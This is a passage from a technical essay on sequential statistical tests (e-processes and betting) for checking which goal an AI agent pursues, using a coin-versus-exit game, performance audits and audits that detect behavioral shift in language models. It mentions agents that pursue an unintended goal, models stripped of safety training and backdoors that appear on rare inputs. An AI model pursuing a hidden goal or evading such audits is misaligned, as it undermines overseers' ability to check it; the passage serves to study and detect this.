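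Huber's factors at the same tolerance, 0.625 and 2.5, give a growth rate of 0.085 for the very clumsy agent. These factors work best against the hardest case in B's set, an exit seeker that takes half the coins. The very clumsy agent is outside that set, so evidence grows faster with factors chosen for its behavior.

### Learning the agent's distribution

In practice the observer doesn't know U, so before each choice Saha and Ramdas estimate it from the earlier choices, adding one imaginary observation of every outcome. They then calculate the best factors for that estimate. If the estimate lies inside the ball, the factor is 1, so the observer does not bet at that level.

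Before the first level of the coin test, the estimated coin probability is one half, and the factors against A's ball are 0.625 for a coin and 2.5 for an exit. If the agent takes the first coin, the estimate rises to two thirds and the factors become 0.83 and 1.67. After three coins in a row, the estimate reaches 0.8, the edge of the ball. The observer then stops betting until exits bring the estimate below 0.8.

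As in the robust test with a learned rival, a bad estimate slows the test but leaves its error guarantee intact. Saha and Ramdas bound this cost by comparing the learned test with the best single set of factors that an observer could have picked after seeing all n choices. With d possible outcomes, the learned test's log evidence falls short by at most

ln C(n + d − 1, d − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The bound holds for every possible sequence of choices. With two outcomes it is ln(n + 1), or 4.6 after 100 levels. With ten outcomes it is about 29, almost ten times the log evidence that a 5% test needs to reject. Merging actions that the candidate goals treat alike would therefore speed up learning, though it would hide any misfit within the merged group.

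### How long rejection takes

No test can reject much faster than the growth rate suggests. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that any test with error rate α that is certain to reject a given distribution needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / Γ

observations, where Γ is the smallest KL divergence of that distribution from any member of the null. For the very clumsy agent and A's ball, this is 3.00/0.105, or about 29 levels. B's ball contains coin probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5, so its closest member is an exit seeker that takes half the coins. The growth rate against that ball is only 0.020, and the minimum is about 149 levels.

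Saha and Ramdas prove that their learned test reaches this minimum in the limit of very small error rates, when the agent's distribution is fixed and includes every outcome. At a 5% error rate, learning still adds enough levels to matter. With an estimate of the average number it adds, the test needs roughly 40 levels to reject A's ball and roughly 240 to reject B's. At an error rate of one in a million, learning adds only about 13% to the minimum for A's ball.

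Agents just outside the ball are harder to detect, because the observer must also discover how small the departure is. An agent that takes 79% of the coins is only 0.01 beyond the edge of A's ball, so rejecting the ball takes at least 9,700 levels on average. Agrawal and colleagues show that a test certain to reject every distribution outside the null needs a sample size larger by an extra factor of order log log(1/Γ) for some sequence of distributions approaching the edge.

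Saha and Ramdas match this rate with another betting process, which works in blocks that double in length. At the end of each block, the observer finds the set of outcomes whose frequency most exceeds the maximum that the ball allows, and bets on that set throughout the next block. The size of the bet is proportional to the excess. For example, if 40% of the levels so far ended at the exit, the excess over A's limit of 20% is 0.2. Each exit in the next block multiplies that block's stake by 1.75, and each coin by 0.79. When the block ends, the observer keeps the proceeds and starts again with a new stake.

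Averaging the two processes gives one test with both properties. Its log evidence is at most ln 2, or 0.69, lower than that of either process alone. Making up a loss of ln 2 takes about seven more levels for A's ball and 34 for B's in the case of the very clumsy agent.

A simulation compared the learned test, without this second process, with Huber's approach. The null was a ball of radius 0.05 around the uniform distribution on four outcomes. Huber's pair was built for a rival with probabilities of 0.37, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.25, but the data came from a distribution with 0.37, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.25. Over 10,000 runs, rejection took an average of 98.1 observations for the learned test, 195.3 for Huber's pair and 52.7 for an observer who knew the real distribution. The extra frequency of the third outcome did not count as evidence in Huber's test, because the rival it was built for gave that outcome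 the same probability as the uniform distribution.

The learned test has an advantage only when there is something to learn. The coin test has only two outcomes, and Huber's factors already suit the very clumsy agent fairly well. They reject A's ball after about 35 levels, slightly sooner than the learned test, which takes about 40. But Huber's factors against A do not show whether the agent fits B, and they miss some agents altogether. If an agent takes 70% of the coins, the evidence from Huber's factors falls on average, while the learned test is certain to reject A's ball eventually.

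That certainty is a drawback when a coin collector's behavior is slightly outside the tolerance. Huber's test usually does not reject such an agent's goal, but the ball-against-complement test, if run long enough, rejects all such agents. The value of ε therefore matters more in this test than in a test between two goals.

### When the tests reject both goals

The observer checks the whole list by running one test per goal on the same choices. The table gives the minimum average number of levels at ε = 0.1, not counting the extra levels needed for learning.

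| Agent | Coin probability | Levels to reject A's ball | Levels to reject B's ball | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin collector that fits the model | 0.9 | inside the ball | 8 | A's model remains |
| Mildly clumsy coin collector | 0.8 | inside the ball | 16 | A's model remains |
| Exit seeker with coins on its way | 0.75 | 406 | 23 | neither fits |
| Very clumsy coin collector | 0.6 | 29 | 149 | neither fits |
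| Exit seeker that fits the model | 0.4 | 8 | inside the ball | B's model remains |

An observer who stops at the first rejection gets the wrong answer for both agents that fit neither model. For the very clumsy agent, A's ball is rejected first, so the observer would conclude by elimination that the agent wants the exit. For the exit seeker that picks up 75% of the coins, B's ball is rejected first, so the observer would conclude that the agent wants coins, even though it has no interest in them. The order of rejections shows only which model is further from the behavior.

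The verdict that no listed model fits needs no correction for running several tests. If the agent lies in one of the balls, a false verdict requires rejecting that ball, which happens at most 5% of the time, even with 50 goals on the list. A long list takes longer to eliminate, because the test must reject every ball, including the one closest to the agent.

The opposite conclusion, that a surviving model fits, has no such guarantee. With the very clumsy agent, B's ball survives the first 100 levels in most runs because the evidence against it grows slowly. To support B's model directly, the observer must reverse the hypotheses and test the null that the agent is at least 0.1 away from that model. Drug researchers use a similar test to show that two drugs have nearly the same effect. Kania and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, this kind of test can resolve the same differences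 as a test of the ball itself.

In the coin test, the observer would have to reject both probabilities of 0.5 or more and probabilities of 0.3 or less. If the agent follows B's model exactly, the slower of these rejections takes at least 149 levels on average. An observer who names B as soon as the test rejects A's ball, after about eight levels, has barely checked that B's model describes the agent.

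Widening the tolerance can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. When ε is below 0.2, the tests eventually reject both balls for the very clumsy agent. From 0.2 up to 0.3, only B's ball contains the agent, so the tests reject the right goal, A, and leave the wrong one, B. From 0.3 upward, both balls contain the agent, so the observer learns nothing about the goal. A cautious observer might therefore choose 0.2 and do worse than with 0.1. Repeating the analysis over a range of tolerances, as the tolerance factor does, would reveal this problem.

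Rejecting A's ball lets us conclude that the agent departs from the model for A by more than ε, but not that the agent lacks goal A. The very clumsy agent heads for the exit in 40% of levels, although A's ball allows at most 20%, and bad jumping explains the difference as well as indifference to coins does. Kania and colleagues make the same point about physics, where a rejection indicates a discrepancy between model and data that may not be a discovery.

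## Goal tests that do not need a full policy model

An observer can test a goal without stating the exact probability of every action. The observer can test a weaker claim that the goal implies, for example that an agent that wants coins takes them at least half the time. The chance of wrongly rejecting coin collecting then stays at most 5%, even for the very clumsy agent, which takes 60% of the coins. But when the agent follows the model for B, rejecting coin collecting takes about 149 levels, compared with four in the ordinary test and eight in Huber's robust test. The observer can also test which of two policy models is closer to the agent's behavior, or replace the policy model with records of agents whose goals are known.

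The studies behind these methods test whether an AI system performs well enough, whether players in a game act strategically, whether an agent will complete its task, or whether a language model's behavior has changed. None of them tests a goal. *Position* (2026) calls for automated ways to infer an agent's implicit objectives from its actions, because human interpretation is slow and subjective. The coin calculations below show how the methods would apply to goals.

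### Testing a weak consequence of the goal

Under the Boltzmann formula, an agent that values the coin more than the exit takes the coin more than half the time, however small its sharpness β. The observer can therefore leave β unspecified and use the null hypothesis that, at every level, the agent takes the coin with a probability of at least 0.5 given everything that came before. This probability may change from level to level.

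Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, show how to bet against a statement about an average. Let X be 1 for a coin and 0 for an exit, and let m be the average under test, here 0.5. The factor for each level is

1 + λ(X − m).

The observer chooses the bet size, λ, before each level. If λ is negative, exits increase the evidence. If the agent takes the coin with probability q, the mean factor is 1 + λ(q − m). This is at most one when λ is negative and q is at least m, so the running product is an e-process and Ville's inequality gives the 5% limit.

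With λ = −0.4, each coin multiplies the evidence by 0.8 and each exit by 1.2. For an agent that follows the model for B, the log evidence grows by

0.4 × ln 0.8 + 0.6 × ln 1.2 = 0.020

per level, so it takes about 149 levels to reach ln 20. No other bet does better against this agent, because 0.8 and 1.2 are also the likelihood ratios of the model for B to an agent that takes exactly half the coins.

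The ordinary and robust tests are certain to reject the very clumsy agent's goal eventually. With this test, the risk of rejecting it is about 0.01%, calculated from Wald's root. The risk is close to 5% only for an agent that takes barely half the coins.

The test doesn't need a model for B either. The observer can set λ from the agent's earlier choices, and a poor setting only makes the test take longer. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that if the null specifies only the exact average, every betting process with mean-one factors has the form above, so the observer only has to choose how much to bet.

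### The price of a weaker null

The ordinary, robust and weak tests can be compared by the share of coins an agent must take for the test to be valid. With two outcomes, the ordinary test is also valid for any agent that takes at least 90% of the coins, and the robust test with a tolerance of 0.1 is valid for any agent that takes at least 80%. The table gives the best bet against an agent that follows the model for B, ignoring overshoot.

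| Lowest coin probability the null allows | Coin and exit factors | Levels to reject A if the agent follows B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ordinary test) | 0.44 and 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 (same null as the robust test) | 0.5 and 3 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 and 2 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 and 1.5 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 149 |

The last step needs so many levels because the model for B has the agent taking 40% of the coins, which is close to half. The observer can make the test faster by moving the coins away from the route to the exit. If an exit seeker then takes only 10% of them, the best factors are 0.2 and 1.8, and rejection takes about eight levels. The detour cannot be too long, because a coin collector must still prefer the coin when it is further away.

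If the agent can also freeze or wander, it may prefer coins to exits and still take coins less than half the time. The observer can score a coin as 1, an exit as 0 and any other outcome as 1/2. The average score is then at least 1/2 exactly when coins are at least as likely as exits. Other outcomes leave the evidence unchanged, so how often the agent freezes doesn't matter.

The guarantee can also hold when some records are corrupted. If up to 5% of the recorded choices may be wrong in any way, the null has to allow averages down to 0.475, and rejection takes about 263 levels instead of 149. For scores without fixed limits, *Huber-robust confidence sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) constructs sequential confidence intervals for a mean that tolerate a stated share of arbitrary corruption. The intervals require an upper limit on the spread of the uncorrupted data.

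Small bets also happen to give some protection against correlated choices. The agent that decides only at every fifth level violates both the weak null and the robust one. But a block of five coins multiplies the evidence by 0.33, and a block of five exits multiplies it by 2.49. With a 0.9 chance of choosing the coin, the mean factor per block is 0.54. The risk of wrong rejection is below 0.1%, compared with 22% in the ordinary test and more than 10% in the robust one.

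The weak null can still be false for an agent whose goal is to collect coins. If the agent succeeds at only 30% of difficult jumps, an observer who keeps choosing such jumps will reject coins as its goal. The null is also true for the exit-seeking agent that picks up 75% of the coins on its way.

Performance audits use null hypotheses of the same kind. In the simplest e-process of Zhou and colleagues, the null is that an AI system's rate of correct answers is at least some minimum, and the numerator of the likelihood ratio uses a rate slightly below that minimum. If the minimum is 0.5 and the numerator uses 0.4, each correct answer multiplies the e-process by 0.8 and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1.2.

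Zhou and colleagues also test the reversed null hypothesis that the auditor's way of choosing cases will eventually settle on groups where the system falls below the floor. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that passing implies good performance on every sizable group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists. An observer who wants to conclude that an agent prefers coins would need a similar assumption about the choice of levels.

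### Testing for strategic play

A goal test can use payoffs instead of action frequencies. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) test whether players in a repeated game are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain on average by changing strategy alone. The observer knows the payoffs for every combination of actions but does not need to know the equilibrium strategies, so the test uses no policy model.

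For each player and each alternative action, let X be the payoff the player received minus the payoff the alternative would have brought, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, X is at least zero on average. The factor is

1 − λX,

with λ between 0 and 1, so the evidence grows in rounds where the alternative would have paid more. The test runs one such process for every alternative action of every player. To keep the overall error rate at α, each process has to reach the total number of actions divided by α.

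If the best alternative would gain a player η per round, the best bet in the worst case is λ = η. Since the observer rarely knows η, Gauthier and colleagues average the process over all values of λ. They prove that, for a threshold b, the average time to detection is then at most

12(ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5)/η².

In their experiment, two players had two actions each, and α was 0.2, so the threshold was 20. The players could gain only about 0.033 per round by deviating, which gives a bound of about 90,000 rounds. This bound is loose. With λ set to the right value, the growth-rate calculation gives only about 5,500 rounds even in the worst case. Gauthier and colleagues also tried a rule that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Two processes that both reach 10 are enough to trigger this rule, and in 300 runs it never raised the alarm later than the stricter rule.

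This is a test of strategic play that assumes the payoffs are known. A goal test would treat the payoffs as part of the hypothesis, and the exact equilibrium null would then be too strict. If an agent's payoff is 1 for a coin and 0 for an exit, the null is that it never loses any payoff by heading for the exit. With λ = 1, each exit then doubles the evidence and each coin leaves it unchanged. Five exits are enough for the evidence to reach 20, and even the agent that fits the model for A gets there after 50 levels on average. The null therefore needs to allow for mistakes. If the agent may lose half a coin per level on average, a bet of 0.4 gives the earlier factors of 0.8 for a coin and 1.2 for an exit. Gauthier and colleagues treat approximate equilibria in an appendix.

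Gauthier and colleagues' method assumes that the players draw their actions independently from the same strategy in every round. It also requires the payoffs of actions that nobody took, which in practice may require a model of the environment. When actions affect later situations, checking for equilibrium would require knowing how the whole game would have unfolded under other actions. For such games, they return to likelihood ratios against a fully specified target policy, which can again be misspecified.

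### Asking which model is closer

The observer can keep both policy models and test only whether one is closer to the agent's real behavior than the other, without assuming that either is correct. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, test the null hypothesis that one model is at least as close to the real distribution as another.

When KL divergence measures closeness, the statistic is the familiar log-likelihood ratio. What changes is the threshold. Instead of a fixed ln 20, Park and colleagues require the summed log ratio to exceed

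1.645 × s × √n

for a 5% error rate, where s is the standard deviation of the log ratio for one choice. Random fluctuations also grow in proportion to √n, so they seldom pass this limit. After 100 levels with an agent whose behavior lies equally far from both models, the limit is about 20.

In one example, the data come from a coin very slightly biased toward heads, and the two models give heads a probability of 25% or 75%. The 75% model is closer to the truth by a tiny margin. Standard universal inference, with the ordinary threshold, uses half the data to pick the better-looking model and the other half to test the alternatives against it. In about a quarter of large datasets, both halves happen to favor the 25% model, and the method excludes the 75% model. With the new threshold, the exclusion rate returns to its nominal level as the data grow.

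These guarantees apply to a sample size fixed in advance, but with two fixed models the betting method gives a sequential version. In the coin test, the log ratio is always either −0.81 or 1.79, so the observer can bet against the null hypothesis that the log ratio's average, given the past, is at most zero. The observer needs about 17 levels to conclude that the model for B is closer if the agent follows that model, and about 172 for the very clumsy agent.

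### The choice of distance, and why closeness is not enough

Which model is closer depends on how the observer measures distance. In the coin test, the closer model changes at a coin probability of 0.65 under total variation distance, 0.678 under Hellinger distance, and 0.688 under KL divergence.

The disagreement becomes extreme when a model gives some action zero probability. Suppose that the agent never misses a coin under the model for A and chooses at random under the rival model. An agent that misses one coin in a thousand is infinitely far from the model for A in KL divergence, so the random model is closer. The model for A is closer in both total variation and Hellinger distance. Park and colleagues use a similar example to argue that KL divergence can be the wrong target. If a short record contains no misses, the observer also cannot tell that the random model is closer in KL divergence.

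With the more stable distances, the general test's error guarantee covers a model only if that model is closer to the agent's behavior than its rival is, by a large enough factor. For total variation the factor is three, because the agent may also differ from both models in actions that the statistic ignores. For Hellinger distance it is about 2.4. When there are only coins and exits, the statistic ignores nothing, and the total variation test checks whether the share of coins is above or below 0.65.

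A test can correctly identify which model is closer to an agent's behavior and still get the agent's goal wrong. The very clumsy agent's behavior is closer to the model for B by all three distances, even though B is not its goal. The error guarantee still holds, because it covers only the statement that B's model is closer.

To infer the goal from which model is closer, the observer has to assume that the agent's distance from the right model is less than half the distance between the two models. In the coin test, the agent's distance must be less than 0.25, which is also the limit on the tolerance in Huber's test. The relative test's advantage is that the observer doesn't need to choose a tolerance below that limit.

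A wider set of models for each goal can also help. Park and colleagues extend their test to compare the best member of one family with the best member of another. If the family for A includes every coin probability from 0.5 to 0.95, it contains the very clumsy agent's exact behavior, so it is closer to that behavior than the other goal's family is. The observer then makes the same weak assumption as in the bounded-mean test, that a coin collector takes at least half the coins, and adds an upper limit to keep the likelihood ratios bounded.

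### Learning the null from labeled records

The observer can learn the probabilities from agents whose goals are known, instead of specifying them by hand. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to task success. Its agents answer questions or solve mathematics problems in several steps, and after each step another model, called a verifier, scores the work so far. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. The aim is to stop failing runs early while rarely stopping successful ones.

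The likelihood ratio is the probability of the scores so far among failing runs divided by their probability among successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues don't know either probability, so they train a classifier on labeled runs to predict failure from the scores. By Bayes' rule, dividing the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives an estimate of the ratio.

An estimated ratio may not have mean one, so a threshold of 1/α does not guarantee a false alarm rate of at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from separate successful runs. They record the highest value the ratio reaches in each run and choose a threshold near the top of these values. If new successful runs come from the same distribution, the false alarm rate is at most α unless the reference runs are unrepresentative, which happens with a small probability δ. This limit holds even if the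 classifier estimates the ratio badly, and a bad estimate only makes the test worse at detecting failures.

For a total error of 5%, they set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%. With these settings, the method never rejects if it has fewer than 116 successful reference runs. In their experiments, a few hundred labeled runs were enough, but with 50 the false alarm rate sometimes exceeded its limit.

The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%.

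| Method | False alarm rate | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold from reference runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A permitted rate of 40% is far looser than the 5% used elsewhere, but the comparison shows that the reference runs keep false alarms within the limit and that the estimated ratio accounts for most of the detection. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator ended failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps at a permitted rate of 30%, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

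Well-calibrated probabilities would not have been enough to control the false alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues describe a verifier that gives 99% of runs a success probability of 0.005 and the rest a probability of 0.5, and is right on average in both groups. Stopping runs only when their probability is below 0.01 still gives a false alarm rate of about 50%, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of all successful runs.

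For a goal test, records of known coin collectors would replace the successful runs, and records of known exit seekers the failing ones. If the known collectors take 60% of the coins and the exit seekers 40%, the learned factors approach 0.67 for a coin and 1.5 for an exit. The test would then protect the very clumsy agent. When the agent follows the model for B, the test would reject A after roughly 37 levels, about a quarter as many as with the weak null. Because each reference is a whole record, the threshold also allows for correlated choices, if the known agents' choices are correlated in the same way.

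### Comparing an agent with a reference agent

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) tests for behavioral change by using one model as the reference for another. An auditor sends the same prompts to an approved language model and to its current version, and a scoring function rates each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two score distributions differ by at most ε.

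A small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, learns to give higher values to scores that are more typical of the approved model. If b is the approved model's score and b′ the current model's, the factor for the next prompt is

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator has a mean of at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so the factor has a mean of at most one. The tolerance reduces the auditor's log evidence by ε at every prompt.

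Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three language models and saved ten versions of each during the process. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts per test, the audit detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The tolerance was set by measuring how far the scores moved under changes that an auditor would accept. Changing the sampling settings of Llama 3 moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038, and at that tolerance the audit detected all five versions that were further trained on unrelated tasks. In a translation audit, adding worked examples to the prompt moved the scores by 0.0072. At that tolerance, the audit distinguished Llama 3 from a model specialized in many languages after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. These measured distances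 are estimates, as is an ε set from held-out agents.

The method depends on a scoring function, and Richter and colleagues note that one for deception may be hard to design. They also note that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on rare inputs.

A direct comparison of this kind could mistake a difference in skill for a difference in goals in the coin test. Suppose the reference is a known collector that takes 60% of the coins, and the tested agent is an exit seeker that takes 40%. With the tolerance set to zero and the best possible φ, the test needs about 76 levels to tell them apart. It needs only about 25 if the reference is a collector that takes 90% of the coins and the tested agent is the very clumsy collector. Because the two collectors differ more than the collector and the exit seeker do, any tolerance large enough to allow for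 the difference in skill would also hide the difference in goals.

### When the reference agents do not resemble the tested one

A test that learns from reference runs assumes that the tested agent resembles the reference agents, rather than that a model assigns the right probabilities to its actions. E-valuator's guarantee holds for agents drawn from the same population as the successful reference runs. If all the known collectors take 90% of the coins, a threshold based on their records protects the clumsy agents no better than the policy model did. Bortolato's simulator-based bets have the same limitation, because they are valid only if the simulator reproduces the tested system under the right conditions.

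The choice of levels has to match as well. A threshold learned on an even mix of levels is of little use for a test that favors levels with difficult jumps. An observer who chooses levels adaptively should apply the same selection rule to the reference agents, so that their records contain the same kinds of levels.

Goal labels are harder to check than E-valuator's labels, which only require comparing an answer with the correct one. A goal label is usually based on how the agent was trained, and this method would have mislabeled Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent. If a tenth of the supposed coin collectors in the reference data actually want the exit, their records will have most of the highest likelihood ratios. A threshold that only 4.5% of the reference records exceed will then lie in the middle of the exit seekers' ratios, so the test will detect fewer than half of the agents that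 seek the exit.

The observer can check one part of the resemblance without knowing the tested agent's goal. On levels where the coin lies right at the exit, both goals lead to the same choice, so misses there reflect a lack of skill. The observer could measure how well the tested agent jumps on these levels and select reference agents that jump about equally well. This would probably help with clumsiness, but it would not reveal a habit that appears only when the coin and the exit are apart, and the test depends on those levels.
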